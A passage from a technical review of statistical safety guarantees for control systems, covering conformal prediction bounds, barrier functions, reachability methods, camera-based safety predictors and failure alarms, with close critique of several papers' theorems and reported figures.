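The reasoning behind such formulas resembles the ranking argument in conformal prediction. Each sampled disturbance acts as a constraint on the search for the best B. With c coefficients to adjust, at most c of these constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. If a new disturbance breaks the condition, adding it to the sample would make it one of the constraints that determine the solution. By exchangeability, the chance that a new disturbance does so is at most c/(M+1). This bound is an average over samples, and the formula turns it into a statement that holds with high confidence.

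A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001 require 4,382 samples. In the team's first test system, which has two state variables, that many samples gave a probability of at least 0.951 of staying safe for five steps, with 99.9% confidence. The bound applied to every state in a region that covered 65% of the safe set. When the team required the condition to hold for every possible disturbance, they could certify only 45% of the safe set, but they could do so with certainty, and the computation took 4 seconds instead of 463.

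The bound applies to a given state and is estimated from sampled data. Barber's theorem rules out informative bounds of this kind for recorded runs whose observations never repeat. They are possible here because all states share one disturbance distribution, so engineers can measure a gust on the straight and use f to predict its effect on the bend. The guarantee fails if the disturbance distribution varies with the state, for example if the wind is stronger at an exposed corner or the tyres slip more at high speed. The engineers would then have to include that dependence in f, which requires knowing more of the dynamics.

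This kind of barrier function gives the same number to every state in the region. Wu and colleagues also use a *stochastic* barrier function, which can distinguish between states. It is never negative and, like the function that Feng, An and Xu search for, at least 1 in every unsafe state, but its expected value may rise by up to λ per step. The chance of staying safe for k steps is then at least

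1 − B(x) − kλ.

This is because, if each run is stopped when it leaves the safe set, the expected value of B after k steps is at most B(x) + kλ. B is at least 1 in every run that has left, so the probability of leaving within k steps is also at most B(x) + kλ.

With sampled disturbances, however, the team can prove this bound for one step only, because their confidence statement applies to each state separately. A sample may represent the disturbances well for the present state and badly for the next. This version also needs far more data. For the settings in the first test system, the theorem requires more than 8 million disturbances. But the stochastic version works on harder systems. For a model of a jet engine, the first method could not certify any region, whereas the stochastic version gave one-step bounds that were on average only 0.01 below those computed from the true distribution.

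### Safe for an unlimited time

A bound of the form (1 − ε)^k shrinks as the horizon k grows. With ε = 0.03, it is 0.86 after 5 steps and less than 0.05 after 100. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid this by looking for a *robust invariant set*, a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. Once the system is inside, it stays safe forever, so only its path to the region is uncertain.

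They prove that the safe set must contain such a region if the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from at least one state. The lane example shows why. The whole lane is invariant if gusts never exceed 0.5. But if gusts of 1.1 are possible, however rare, two in a row from the same side will eventually come and push the car out of the lane, whatever its offset.

To bound the chance of reaching the invariant set, the team uses a barrier function that grows by a factor γ, now larger than 1, at each step outside the set. If B can't exceed H and its present value is at least b, the system must arrive within

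K = ⌊log_γ(H/b)⌋ + 1

steps, as long as no disturbance breaks the condition on the way. The chance of staying safe for ever is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K, where K counts only the steps until arrival.

In one test, the largest possible invariant set covered 10% of the safe set. With ε = 0.03, the method certified a region covering 87% of the safe set. From one state in this region, the system needed at most two steps to reach the invariant set, so its probability of staying safe forever was at least 0.97², or 0.94. Some other states in the region had much weaker bounds. Averaged over three repetitions, 43% of the safe set had a guaranteed probability of at least 0.8 of staying safe forever.

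The proof requires more knowledge than the finite-time version. The engineers must know the full range of possible disturbances, and they can't determine it from a sample, because the strongest gust on record need not be the strongest possible. If the range is wrong, the system can leave the supposedly invariant set, and the bound for unlimited time no longer holds.

### Learned motion with conformal error bounds

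Suppose f is also unknown, but the engineers can measure the state and record runs. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict the next state and use conformal prediction to bound its errors.

Bounding the error of a single step and letting it accumulate quickly gives a bound too loose to be useful. If each prediction is off by up to 1 centimetre and existing errors grow by 10% per step, the bound after 50 steps is more than 11 metres. Computing it also requires knowing how fast errors grow, which depends on the unknown dynamics.

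The team instead applies the network t times in a row from the starting state and treats the result as a single forecast, which they compare with the recorded state after t steps. The calibration runs then give a radius for each t that includes the error accumulated over those steps. To make all K radii hold at once, they use either the union bound or the weighted maximum error, as with forecasts of whole runs. With 1,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, the union bound can cover up to 100 steps.

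Each start now has a ball around every forecast state. A start passes if none of its balls touches an unsafe state. If a fraction v of N fresh starts pass, the theorem gives the lower bound

(v − √(ln(2/β) / (2N))) · (1 − δ) · (1 − β)

for the chance that a run from a random start stays safe. For N = 2,000, β = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.83 at most.

The theorem's factor 1 − δ depends on a pointwise guarantee that, from every fixed starting state, the run stays within its balls with probability at least 0.9. Split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starts, so the formula can be wrong. Suppose only 20% of starts pass. Half of the runs from these starts leave their balls and crash, and the other half stay safe. The runs from the remaining 80% of starts all stay within their balls but crash anyway, because those balls reach into unsafe states. Then 90% of all runs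 stay within their balls, as conformal prediction guarantees. Ignoring the corrections for sampling, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, but only 10% of runs are safe.

Subtracting δ instead of multiplying by 1 − δ fixes this, since at most a fraction δ of all runs can be both in a passing group and outside their balls. The result changes little when nearly all starts pass. However, this does not restore a guarantee for the individual start, because the network's errors may be larger in some parts of the state space than in others, while the radius for each t is the same everywhere.

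For a finished controller, counting safe runs would do better. If all 2,000 runs from the fresh starts stay safe, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safety probability of at least 0.97 with 95% confidence, without a network. The forecasts are more useful during design. The team builds a smooth approximation of the safety check into the controller's training, so that training directly enlarges the verified horizon. A crash count can't be used this way because it provides no gradient.

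The results suggest that this works. In the cart-pole problem, a cart must keep a pole balanced by moving back and forth. None of the five controllers trained by other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. The new controller had a high guaranteed probability of staying safe for at least 50 steps. With simulated drones, two of the other methods matched the new one over long horizons, but their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

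Exchangeability can fail in two ways. Training changes the controller, so the engineers have to recalibrate afterwards. A supervisor also can't restart the forecast partway through a run. The cart-pole runs all begin with the pole within 0.05 radians of upright, while the safety limit is 0.2 radians. The calibration set therefore contains no forecasts that begin with the pole leaning by 0.15 radians, when a supervisor would most want one. The method also assumes perfect measurement of the state, a limitation that Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

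### A learned safety value

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* asks what the best possible controller could still achieve. Let ℓ(x) be the present margin of safety, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have from state x if it does its best to avoid failure. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres away has a margin of 20 metres. But if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, so its value is zero or less. In discrete time the value satisfies

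V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u))}.

The smallest future margin is the present margin or the smallest margin after the best available action, whichever is smaller. Solving this relation exactly determines whether each state is safe, but doing so on a grid is practical only for small systems. With ten state variables and 50 grid points for each, the grid has about 10^17 states.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, train a neural network to approximate a discounted version of V, together with a safe controller trained to achieve it. The car normally follows an ordinary controller. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state, and if that state's learned value is too low, the safe controller takes over.

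The network may overestimate the value the safe controller can achieve, so the team corrects its estimates. They simulate runs, pick one state from each, and let the safe controller take over from that state. The nonconformity score is the amount by which the learned value exceeds the value achieved. They compute the conformal bound C from 10,000 scores, and the filter switches to the safe controller when the learned value minus C is zero or less.

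This method needs no equations, but it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and predict the next one, which is a dynamics model in the form of a program. Even with this model, the method gives no guarantee for an individual state, as the exact V would. It uses the same correction C for all states, and the corrected value is a valid lower bound only for a fraction 1 − δ of states like those in the calibration set.

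The states that the car meets in use may not be like those. The team collected the calibration states with a filter that switched at a learned value of zero. The corrected filter switches earlier, which leads the car into other situations. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate exchangeability, and their tests suggest that it matters. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic, they ran each version 50 times at δ = 0.06:

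| Controller | C | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | – | 23 of 50 |
| Filter with the best of five networks | 0.87 | 1 of 50 |
| Filter with the worst of five networks | 2.37 | 11 of 50 |
| Filter combining all five | – | 2 of 50 |

The network with the largest correction did worst. The team thinks this network handed over to its safe controller so early that the controller faced situations it had rarely seen in training. With 50 runs each, the difference between one failure and two could easily be random, but the difference between one and eleven is hard to attribute to chance.

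To get a guarantee despite this problem, the team tests the finished filter on N fresh runs and counts the failures k. They state that the chance of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Their proof chooses the conformal level after seeing k, which the conformal theorem does not permit. The lower quantiles of this distribution are still valid bounds because they equal the lower Clopper–Pearson limits for a proportion. With two failures in 50 runs, the chance of a safe run is at least 0.88 with 95% confidence. The value function helped make the car safer, but this calculation uses only the run counts. The resulting guarantee is an average over starting states.

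### Only a sampler of runs

Counting can't show that every starting state is safe. Showing that requires knowing the shape of the reachable set, which contains all the states where runs may end after time T. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many runs it takes to recover this set from end points alone, when the motion is deterministic but unknown.

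Many sampling methods guarantee that a run has at most a small probability, such as 0.1%, of ending outside the estimated set, but they do not limit where the missed runs end. Those runs might all start in one small patch of states and end against a wall, far from the estimated set. Liu and colleagues therefore require every point of the true set to lie within a distance r of the estimate, and every point of the estimate to lie within r of the true set.

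No number of samples achieves this without assumptions, since a spike in the set can be so thin that no run ever lands in it. The team imposes three conditions:

- The set of starting states has no thin spikes or inward cusps. Formally, its complement has *positive reach*: every point close enough to the complement has a single nearest point in it.
- The velocity is *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. Neighbouring runs then drift apart by a factor of at most e^{LT}.
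- The sampling covers all starting states, with a density of at least a fixed fraction of the uniform density.

Together these ensure that every neighbourhood of radius r in the reachable set receives a minimum share of the runs. With enough runs, each neighbourhood probably contains at least one. The number required grows, apart from constants and logarithms, like

(e^{LT} R / r)^n,

where n is the number of state variables and R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states.

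A better algorithm can't escape this growth. The team constructs pairs of systems whose reachable sets differ by more than 2r but whose end points are hard to tell apart, much as the coin-flip track and the fixed-fate track produced the same recordings. Any estimator that works from independent end points must fail on one of the two unless it has enough of them. For R = 10r and a 5% chance of failure, their lower bound works out as follows:

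| State variables | Runs needed at the least, LT = 1 | Runs needed at the least, LT = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 1,571 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 2.1 million |
| 6 | 7.3 million | 2.9 billion |

These are minimum figures for the hardest systems that meet the conditions. The number the team proves sufficient is much larger, about 163,000 for two variables and LT = 1 with uniform sampling, even if the estimate only has to come within r of every reachable point. The true requirement lies between the two.

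With 2,000 runs, the engineers can estimate the average probability of safety to within about 0.03, whether the system has two state variables or two hundred. Under the conditions on geometry and smoothness, they can also make a statement about every starting state, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with both the number of variables and the horizon. If they knew f, they could follow whole sets of states through the equations instead of relying on a run to land in each neighbourhood.

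In experiments with a simulated robot arm, an adaptive method that searched for informative starting states needed fewer runs than uniform sampling, but its accuracy still fell as the number of dimensions grew. The lower bound does not formally cover adaptive sampling, so a better strategy is still possible in principle.

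## How close have camera-based predictors come without a model?

All the methods so far have had some access to the physical state, through an equation for the motion, a measurement, or at least a record of where each run ended. A car that drives by camera may have none of these while in use. Mao and colleagues tried to use images alone to estimate the chance that such a car stays safe, with both f and o unknown. Their 2025 paper extends their 2024 conference paper, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, but the two disagree on several points, including which design works better.

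The team tested its predictors on a simulated racing car, which has to stay on its track, and a simulated cart-pole, which counts as safe while the pole is within 6 degrees of upright. The 2025 paper adds the Donkey Car, a small physical car that has to stay in the right-hand lane of a two-lane track. In the 2024 tests, the racing-car predictor used the last 15 images to estimate whether the car would be on the track up to 200 steps later. According to the instructions for the code of *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, the team edited the simulator to report the car's position so that they could label the recordings.

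### Two ways to predict from images

The *direct* design, which the team calls monolithic, is a single classifier that takes the recent images and outputs a score for "safe" at one fixed horizon, so engineers must retrain it for each new horizon. In some versions, an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them) first reduces each image from 4,096 pixels to 32 numbers. An LSTM, a network for sequences, then processes those numbers.

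The *forecast-then-judge* design, or composite, uses a world model. A forecaster predicts the camera image k steps ahead, usually in compressed form, and a separate network, the judge, classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. The judge is accurate on real images but much less so on forecasts, which can be badly distorted. For the racing car, the judge classified 0.42% of unsafe real images as safe, but 52.78% of unsafe images in a set of strongly distorted forecasts. Adapting the judge to each forecast as it arrives reduced the second figure to 7.07%.

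The team expected the direct design to win at short horizons and the forecasters at long ones, because only the forecasters learn how the car moves. In 2024 they found the opposite: the forecasters got worse faster as the horizon grew. The 2025 paper reports that forecasters are better after all. Its main measure is the F1 score, which combines both types of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts safe cases predicted safe, FP unsafe cases predicted safe, and FN safe cases predicted unsafe. Here are the best scores for each design in 2025:

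| System and horizon | Best direct design | Best forecast-then-judge design |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 steps | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Racing car, 120 steps | 80.9% | 89.4% |
| Racing car, 180 steps | 75.1% | 79.0% |
| Cart pole, 10 steps | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Cart pole, 20 steps | 94.5% | 99.1% |
| Cart pole, 30 steps | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Donkey Car, 30 steps | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| Donkey Car, 60 steps | 83.7% | 83.7% |
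| Donkey Car, 90 steps | 77.2% | 77.2% |

The forecasters' lead on the racing car at 120 and 180 steps comes from one new architecture. It compresses images into a fixed vocabulary of codes and forecasts those codes with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Every other forecaster scored below the best direct design at those horizons. On the physical car, the forecasters at best tied with the direct designs. The reversal between the two papers is therefore stronger evidence about this one forecaster than about the two designs in general.

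The method also depends on danger being visible in the sensor data, as Mao and colleagues point out, and no architecture removes this limit. A camera can show a car drifting towards the edge of the track, but not the stress inside an aircraft's wing.

### From scores to probabilities

The classifiers' raw scores tended to be too low when they were below 0.5 and too high when they were above it. Mao and colleagues corrected them using a separate calibration set. They tried seven standard methods, including temperature scaling and histogram binning, and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error.

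For the racing car, *isotonic regression* usually worked best. It fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose that equal numbers of cases have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and that 50%, 70% and 60% of them stay safe. The last two percentages are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them, giving corrected chances of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.65. For the other two systems, an ensemble of nearly non-decreasing curves worked best.

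Choosing by calibration error is risky, because a correction that blurs the difference between safe and dangerous situations can beat one that preserves it.

### The conformal algorithm, line by line

The corrected probabilities have no guarantee yet. To get one, the team uses a third data set, the validation set. It consists of *windows*, which are short sequences of images, each labeled with what happened k steps later. The racing car's validation set has 60,000 windows. The algorithm works as follows, using the racing car's settings from 2024 as an example.

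1. Sort the windows by predicted safety chance and divide them into Q = 10 bins of equal size. Each bin then holds 6,000 windows.
2. From one bin, draw a batch of N = 1,000 windows at random, with replacement, so the same window can appear more than once.
3. Compute the mean predicted chance q_i in the batch and the fraction p_i of its windows that stayed safe.
4. Record the gap |q_i − p_i| as the nonconformity score.
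5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are M = 200 gaps.
6. Take the ⌈(M+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest gap as the bound c for this bin. For α = 0.05, this is the 191st.
7. Do the same for the other bins.

When the car is in use, the predictor outputs a probability p̂, looks up the bound c for the bin containing p̂, and reports the interval from p̂ − c to p̂ + c.

The published conference paper uses a different rank in step 6, ⌈(M/2+1)(1−α)⌉. With 200 gaps, that selects the 96th smallest, which would cover only about half of all gaps. The formula probably comes from a version of conformal prediction in which M counts the data before half of it goes to training. The longer online text of *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* and the 2025 paper both use M + 1 instead.

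The published version also reports lower average bounds than the online text, at 0.022 rather than 0.0924 for the racing car and 0.0041 rather than 0.0409 for the cart pole. If the gaps were normally distributed around zero, the change of rank would account for a factor of about three, but the cart-pole figures differ by a factor of ten.

### Coverage and bounds

Mao and colleagues checked how often the gaps in the test data stayed within the bounds. The target was 95%:

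| System | Coverage | Average bound c |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.24% ± 4.75% | 0.0924 ± 0.0438 |
| Cart pole | 96.09% ± 5.71% | 0.0409 ± 0.0200 |
| Donkey Car | 98.52% ± 3.76% | 0.0628 ± 0.0296 |

Average coverage is above the target for all three systems, though the spreads suggest that coverage fell short in some cases. Based on these results, the team considers the intervals reliable and informative enough for planning.

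The bounds for the racing car differ greatly between designs. The online text of 2024 lists 60 bounds, for six predictors at ten horizons each, and their mean is exactly 0.0924. The 40 bounds for direct predictors average 0.016, and the 20 for forecasters average 0.245. At 200 steps, one forecaster's bound was 0.41, so a prediction of 0.5 would come with an interval from 0.09 to 0.91. The 2025 paper reports the same averages and spreads for the racing car and the cart pole, to the last digit, so these figures apparently describe the 2024 predictors and not the newer transformers.

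The average for the Donkey Car is also hard to interpret. The 24 calibration errors reported for this car after correction average 0.090, more than the average bound of 0.063. Bounds that contain more than 98% of the gaps can hardly average less than the gaps do, so the two averages probably cover different predictors, horizons or bins.

### Well calibrated, with many missed violations

Correction usually reduced the calibration error a great deal. The table below shows the longest horizon for each system. The last column gives the false positive rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier predicted to be safe:

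| Predictor | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score after | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, direct, single network | 0.139 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 54% |
| Racing car, LSTM forecaster | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.264 | 35% |
| Racing car, transformer forecaster with codes | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 36% |
| Cart pole, direct, single network | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 34% |
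| Cart pole, two-way LSTM forecaster | 0.464 | 0.142 | 0.126 | 46% |
| Donkey Car, direct, single network | 0.280 | 0.075 | 0.216 | 43% |
| Donkey Car, direct, two-way LSTM | 0.271 | 0.235 | 0.073 | 48% |
| Donkey Car, LSTM forecaster | 0.243 | 0.032 | 0.138 | 37% |

For the racing car at 180 steps, all eight designs had false positive rates between 34% and 54%, yet none had a calibration error above 0.047 after correction. These results are compatible. If a calibrated predictor outputs 0.6 for a group of cases, a supervisor who treats everything above 0.5 as safe will miss every violation in that group. With a threshold of 0.9, the supervisor would catch more violations but get more false alarms. The rates in the table come from safe-or-unsafe labels, so they don't show how the corrected probabilities would perform at a stricter threshold.

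Correction worked less well on the physical car. The direct two-way LSTM still had a calibration error of 0.235 at 90 steps, meaning its predictions were off by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Even the transformer forecaster with codes, the best predictor for the racing car, had an error of 0.146.

The LSTM forecaster for the racing car has an excellent calibration error, 0.0007, but a poor Brier score, 0.264. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so a perfectly calibrated predictor has an expected score of at most 0.25. The forecaster's higher score therefore indicates miscalibration that its calibration error does not reflect, presumably because errors within a bin cancelled. The conformal bounds, which use bins of equal size, support this. They average 0.33 for this forecaster at 180 steps in the 2024 online text.

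In 8 of the 144 pairs of scores in the 2025 paper, the calibration error is larger than the square root of the Brier score. This is impossible if both scores were computed on the same predictions, because averaging the errors within a bin can't make them larger. For example, the Donkey Car's direct two-way LSTM has a corrected calibration error of 0.129 at 30 steps, but its Brier score of 0.0042 allows at most 0.065. A likely explanation is that the two scores come from different experiments. For three of the older racing-car designs, the calibration errors are identical to those of 2024, but the Brier scores are not.

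### A bound for a bin, not for an image

Mao and colleagues seek an interval around the probability of safety given the images, but their theorem bounds only the average error within a bin.

For example, the monitor that always outputs 0.9 on a track that is foggy half of the time reports an interval from 0.88 to 0.92, because batches of 1,000 windows give a bound of about 0.019. The true chance is 1.0 in clear air and 0.8 in fog, so the interval doesn't contain the true chance for any image in the bin.

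Barber's theorem implies that refining the algorithm cannot close this gap without further assumptions. When the chance of safety is a constant 0.9, the theorem requires intervals to have an average width of at least 0.75, but an interval of ±0.0924 is only 0.185 wide.

The team acknowledges that they need guarantees on average safety probabilities within bins, not on single predictions, and that the guarantee is "relative to the binned dataset". But they also make the pointwise claim that the reported interval contains the true probability of safety in a fraction 1 − α of cases.

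### Resampling the same bin

Even as a guarantee for bins, the theorem covers less than it seems to. This follows from the algorithm as printed.

Every recorded score is the gap in a batch drawn from the same 6,000 windows, so the next score is exchangeable with these only if it is the gap in another batch drawn from those windows. The theorem is correct for such a batch, but it doesn't help an engineer, who already knows all 6,000 outcomes and needs to know how large the gap will be on future runs.

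Suppose the predictor outputs 0.9 throughout a bin where the true average chance is 0.8, so the true gap is 0.1. If the 6,000 windows are independent, the observed gap will usually be within 0.01 of the true gap. Resampling in batches of 1,000 adds a margin of about 0.02 to the observed gap, so c almost always exceeds the true gap.

But the margin depends on the batch size, which the engineers choose. With batches of a million, the random variation between batches nearly disappears, so c almost equals the observed gap and is smaller than the true gap for about 45% of validation sets. The theorem's 95% coverage still holds for both batch sizes, because it applies only to further batches from the same bin. Drawing more batches doesn't help, because they contain no new information about the road.

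The conformal argument applies to future runs only if the engineers fill every batch with new, independent cases. At α = 0.05, they would need at least 19 batches per bin. With ten bins and 1,000 cases per batch, that is 190,000 cases, more than three times the size of the racing car's validation set. With 200 batches per bin, they would need 2 million.

Mao and colleagues could give their predictor a genuine binned guarantee without a model of the dynamics by replacing each prediction with the fraction of safe cases in its bin and using Gupta and colleagues' bound for histogram binning instead of resampling. That bound doesn't use batches, and it is at most about 0.026 for ten bins of 6,000 independent cases each. The guarantee would hold even with a camera and neural networks, but the cases must be independent.

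### Windows and runs

The theorem assumes that the windows in a bin are independent draws. Consecutive windows of 15 images share 14 images, so windows from one run are far from independent. The code instructions for *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* specify 20,000 validation samples for each controller but not the number of runs.

If each run supplied 1,000 windows, the 60,000 validation windows would come from only 60 runs. In the worst case, all windows from the same run in a bin have the same outcome, so a bin's 6,000 windows contain only 60 independent outcomes. In the example with a true gap of 0.1, the observed gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Resampling would still add a margin of only 0.02, because it treats the windows as independent. The bound would be too small for about a third of validation sets.

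Good coverage on test data doesn't rule this out. Both papers describe randomly splitting the data into training, calibration, validation and test sets. If the team shuffled individual windows, the test set contains close neighbours of the validation windows, and the bounds would hold on it even if they failed on a new drive. The code's instructions list a separate number of samples for each set, so the sets may instead come from different drives, which would make the test more convincing. Splitting the data by whole runs, and reporting the number of runs, would show whether the bounds hold on new drives.

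### Half safe, half unsafe

Violations become more common in the recordings as the horizon grows, so the team resamples the training data to make half of the cases unsafe. This helps a classifier learn from rare violations, but the probabilities it learns reflect the resampled mix of cases instead of the recorded one.

Let b be the chance of a violation in the balanced data after certain images, and v the share of violations in real use. If balancing changes nothing except the proportions of safe and unsafe cases, Bayes' rule gives the real chance of a violation after those images:

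bv / (bv + (1 − b)(1 − v)).

If violations are 1% of cases in use, a violation probability of 0.5 on balanced data becomes 0.01, 0.9 becomes 0.083, and 0.99 becomes 0.5. A supervisor who took over whenever the balanced predictor gave a 50% chance of a violation would be right about once in a hundred times. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but users would soon stop trusting a monitor that raises so many false alarms.

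Balancing the training data does no lasting harm if the later correction uses data with the natural mix of safe and unsafe cases. Balancing the test data is worse, because the measured calibration error then applies to a setting where half of all cases are violations. The 2024 paper balanced both sets, whereas the 2025 paper mentions balancing only the training set. The scores in the 2025 paper suggest that at least the cart pole's test set was unbalanced. At 10 steps, the LSTM forecaster achieved an F1 score of 99.65% with a false positive rate of 10.38%, which is possible only if at most 6.3% of cases are unsafe. However, the racing-car calibration errors that the 2025 paper repeats from 2024 come from balanced test data.

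Balanced data also makes F1 scores harder to interpret. On a balanced test set, a predictor that always outputs "safe" has an F1 score of 67%. In the *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* tests at 200 steps, the direct predictors scored between 69% and 72%, only slightly better than always answering "safe". The forecasters that used an LSTM on compressed images scored between 36% and 60%.

Copying violations to balance the data also makes the samples dependent. If 600 of 60,000 windows are violations, a balanced set of the same size contains each violation about 50 times. An error bound that treats the copies as independent will be far too narrow.

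### Work since then

The 2026 tests of the indoor car by Mao and colleagues, described earlier, continue this line of work. Other groups use world models to decide what a robot should do next. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot must avoid spilling the contents of a bottle. Its world model predicts the results of the next few actions and estimates the chance of a spill at each step. If the chance at any step reaches a threshold, a fallback controller takes over. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, so the guarantee applies to the decision to switch and doesn't require the estimated chance to be calibrated. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also uses a world model for control, and combines conformal prediction with robust model predictive control.

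*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes separating forecasting from safety decisions more strictly. The world model supplies forecasts, their uncertainty and any premises it could not confirm, and a separate safety filter accepts, changes or rejects the proposed action. The filter relies on its own assumptions, and conclusions about safety still depend on assumptions about the dynamics, the state estimate and the bounds on uncertainty. One proposed check is whether a backup manoeuvre is still feasible. For a racing car entering a bend, that depends on how quickly the car can slow down, which a camera image alone does not show.

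## What do failure alarms guarantee without a model?

Many supervisors need only an alarm that sounds before most failures and otherwise stays quiet, not a probability. The alarm's *miss rate* is the fraction of failing runs in which it stays silent, and its *false alarm rate* is the fraction of safe runs in which it sounds. Engineers can count misses and false alarms in recorded runs, but they never observe a safety chance. Barber's theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful bounds on these rates, even when the only input is a camera image.

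### A threshold from recorded failures

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) bounds the miss rate by calibrating on failures alone. Suppose a monitor gives each of the racing car's runs a danger score, and the engineers have N recorded departures from the track that they did not use to train the monitor. They then choose a tolerable miss rate ε.

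1. Compute the danger scores of the N failures and sort them.
2. Let j be ε(N+1), rounded down.
3. Take the j-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. Sound the alarm in a new run if its score reaches the threshold.

The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction applies to any new failure that is exchangeable with the recorded ones. The alarm misses it only if its score is among the j lowest of all N + 1 scores. Without ties,

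P(no alarm | failure) = j/(N+1) ≤ ε,

and ties can only lower this probability.

The threshold exists only if j is at least 1, which requires N ≥ 1/ε − 1, as for any split conformal bound. For ε = 0.05, that means 19 recorded failures. With 19 failures, the threshold is the lowest of their danger scores, and a new failure scores below it with probability 1/20. With fewer failures, the engineers can keep the guarantee only by also sounding the alarm at random. Luo and colleagues prove that an alarm that relies on the ranking of the scores must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (N+1)ε. With nine failures and ε = 0.05, it would sound in at least half of all safe runs.

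Their own theorem is slightly weaker because it adds 1/(N+1) to the miss rate to allow for rounding. Read literally, it requires more than 19 failures for a 5% guarantee, but they recommend about 30 in practice.

As with other conformal bounds, the 5% miss rate is an average over calibration sets. If the 19 failures are independent, the alarm misses more than 5% of future failures for 38% of calibration sets, and more than 10% for 14% of them. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own alarm misses at most 5% of future failures can keep the lowest score as the threshold but record 59 failures, since 0.95^59 is just below 0.05. Luo and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate how many failures such a guarantee needs and get about 600, which is far more than necessary for an alarm that catches every recorded failure.

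The bound is also marginal, so an alarm with a 5% miss rate may miss every failure on ice.

The team tested the method on recorded city driving from Boston and Singapore. An off-the-shelf network forecast the movements of other road users, and the danger score depended on the forecast distance to the nearest one. With 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the theorem's bound and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. The team also tested the alarm on predicting when a robot would fail to pick up an object. At ε = 0.05, it missed 5% of failures and sounded in 11% of successful attempts. At ε = 0.1, it missed 10% of failures and sounded in 4% of successful attempts.

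The forecasting network serves as a dynamics model here, but the proof does not require it to be accurate. To demonstrate this, the team replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%.

### From a single verdict to a whole run

A monitor usually checks a run many times a second, so its guarantee has to cover all of these checks. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) achieve this in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* by calibrating on the moment of failure. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one as soon as it looks unsafe, and the states or images at those moments form the calibration set. The danger score is high when the current state is close to one of these and far from states in safe runs.

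The guarantee holds for whole runs because an alarm that stays silent throughout a failing run is also silent at the moment of failure, and the probability of silence at that moment is at most ε. Checking more often therefore cannot raise the miss rate, although it can add false alarms.

The team also proves that with this score, the same failures can serve as both reference points and the calibration set, which helps when failures are scarce. With 25 recorded failures, their method could guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26, or about 4%. A random forest, a standard classifier, needed 15 of those failures for training, leaving ten for calibration, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/11, or about 9%. The two methods were about equally good at avoiding false alarms.

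In a test with camera images, a learned controller had to fly a simulated drone through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed certain to miss the gate. The alarm needed no equations for the drone or the camera. The team compressed each image to 400 numbers and fitted the alarm to 30 failures and 100 safe flights, repeating this for 20 random splits of the data. The alarm's average miss rate stayed below ε for every compression method they tried.

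Under the theorem, an alarm in the last instant counts as a success, even if nobody has time to react. To allow time to react, the person labelling the runs can stop them early, or engineers can move the label to an earlier moment. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose handling is only partly known. The pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, and the run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The calibration set contains the sensor readings from 0.25 seconds before each failure, so a later alarm counts as a miss.

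Their monitor predicts the aircraft's motion 0.25 seconds ahead from its three latest readings and compares the prediction with those from recorded failures and safe runs. The team fitted it to ten data sets with 50 failures each and tested it on 500 runs. The miss rate stayed within the bound. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, gave fewer false alarms, but engineers can use such a score only when they can write down the safety limit. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a simple signal, so a pilot would need more warning.

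All of these failures were simulated with randomly chosen aircraft parameters, because nobody can record 50 real failures. The guarantee is therefore model-based. As with the simulated calibration runs of Vahs and colleagues, it holds for a real aircraft only if the simulator is right.

### When the camera cannot see the hazard

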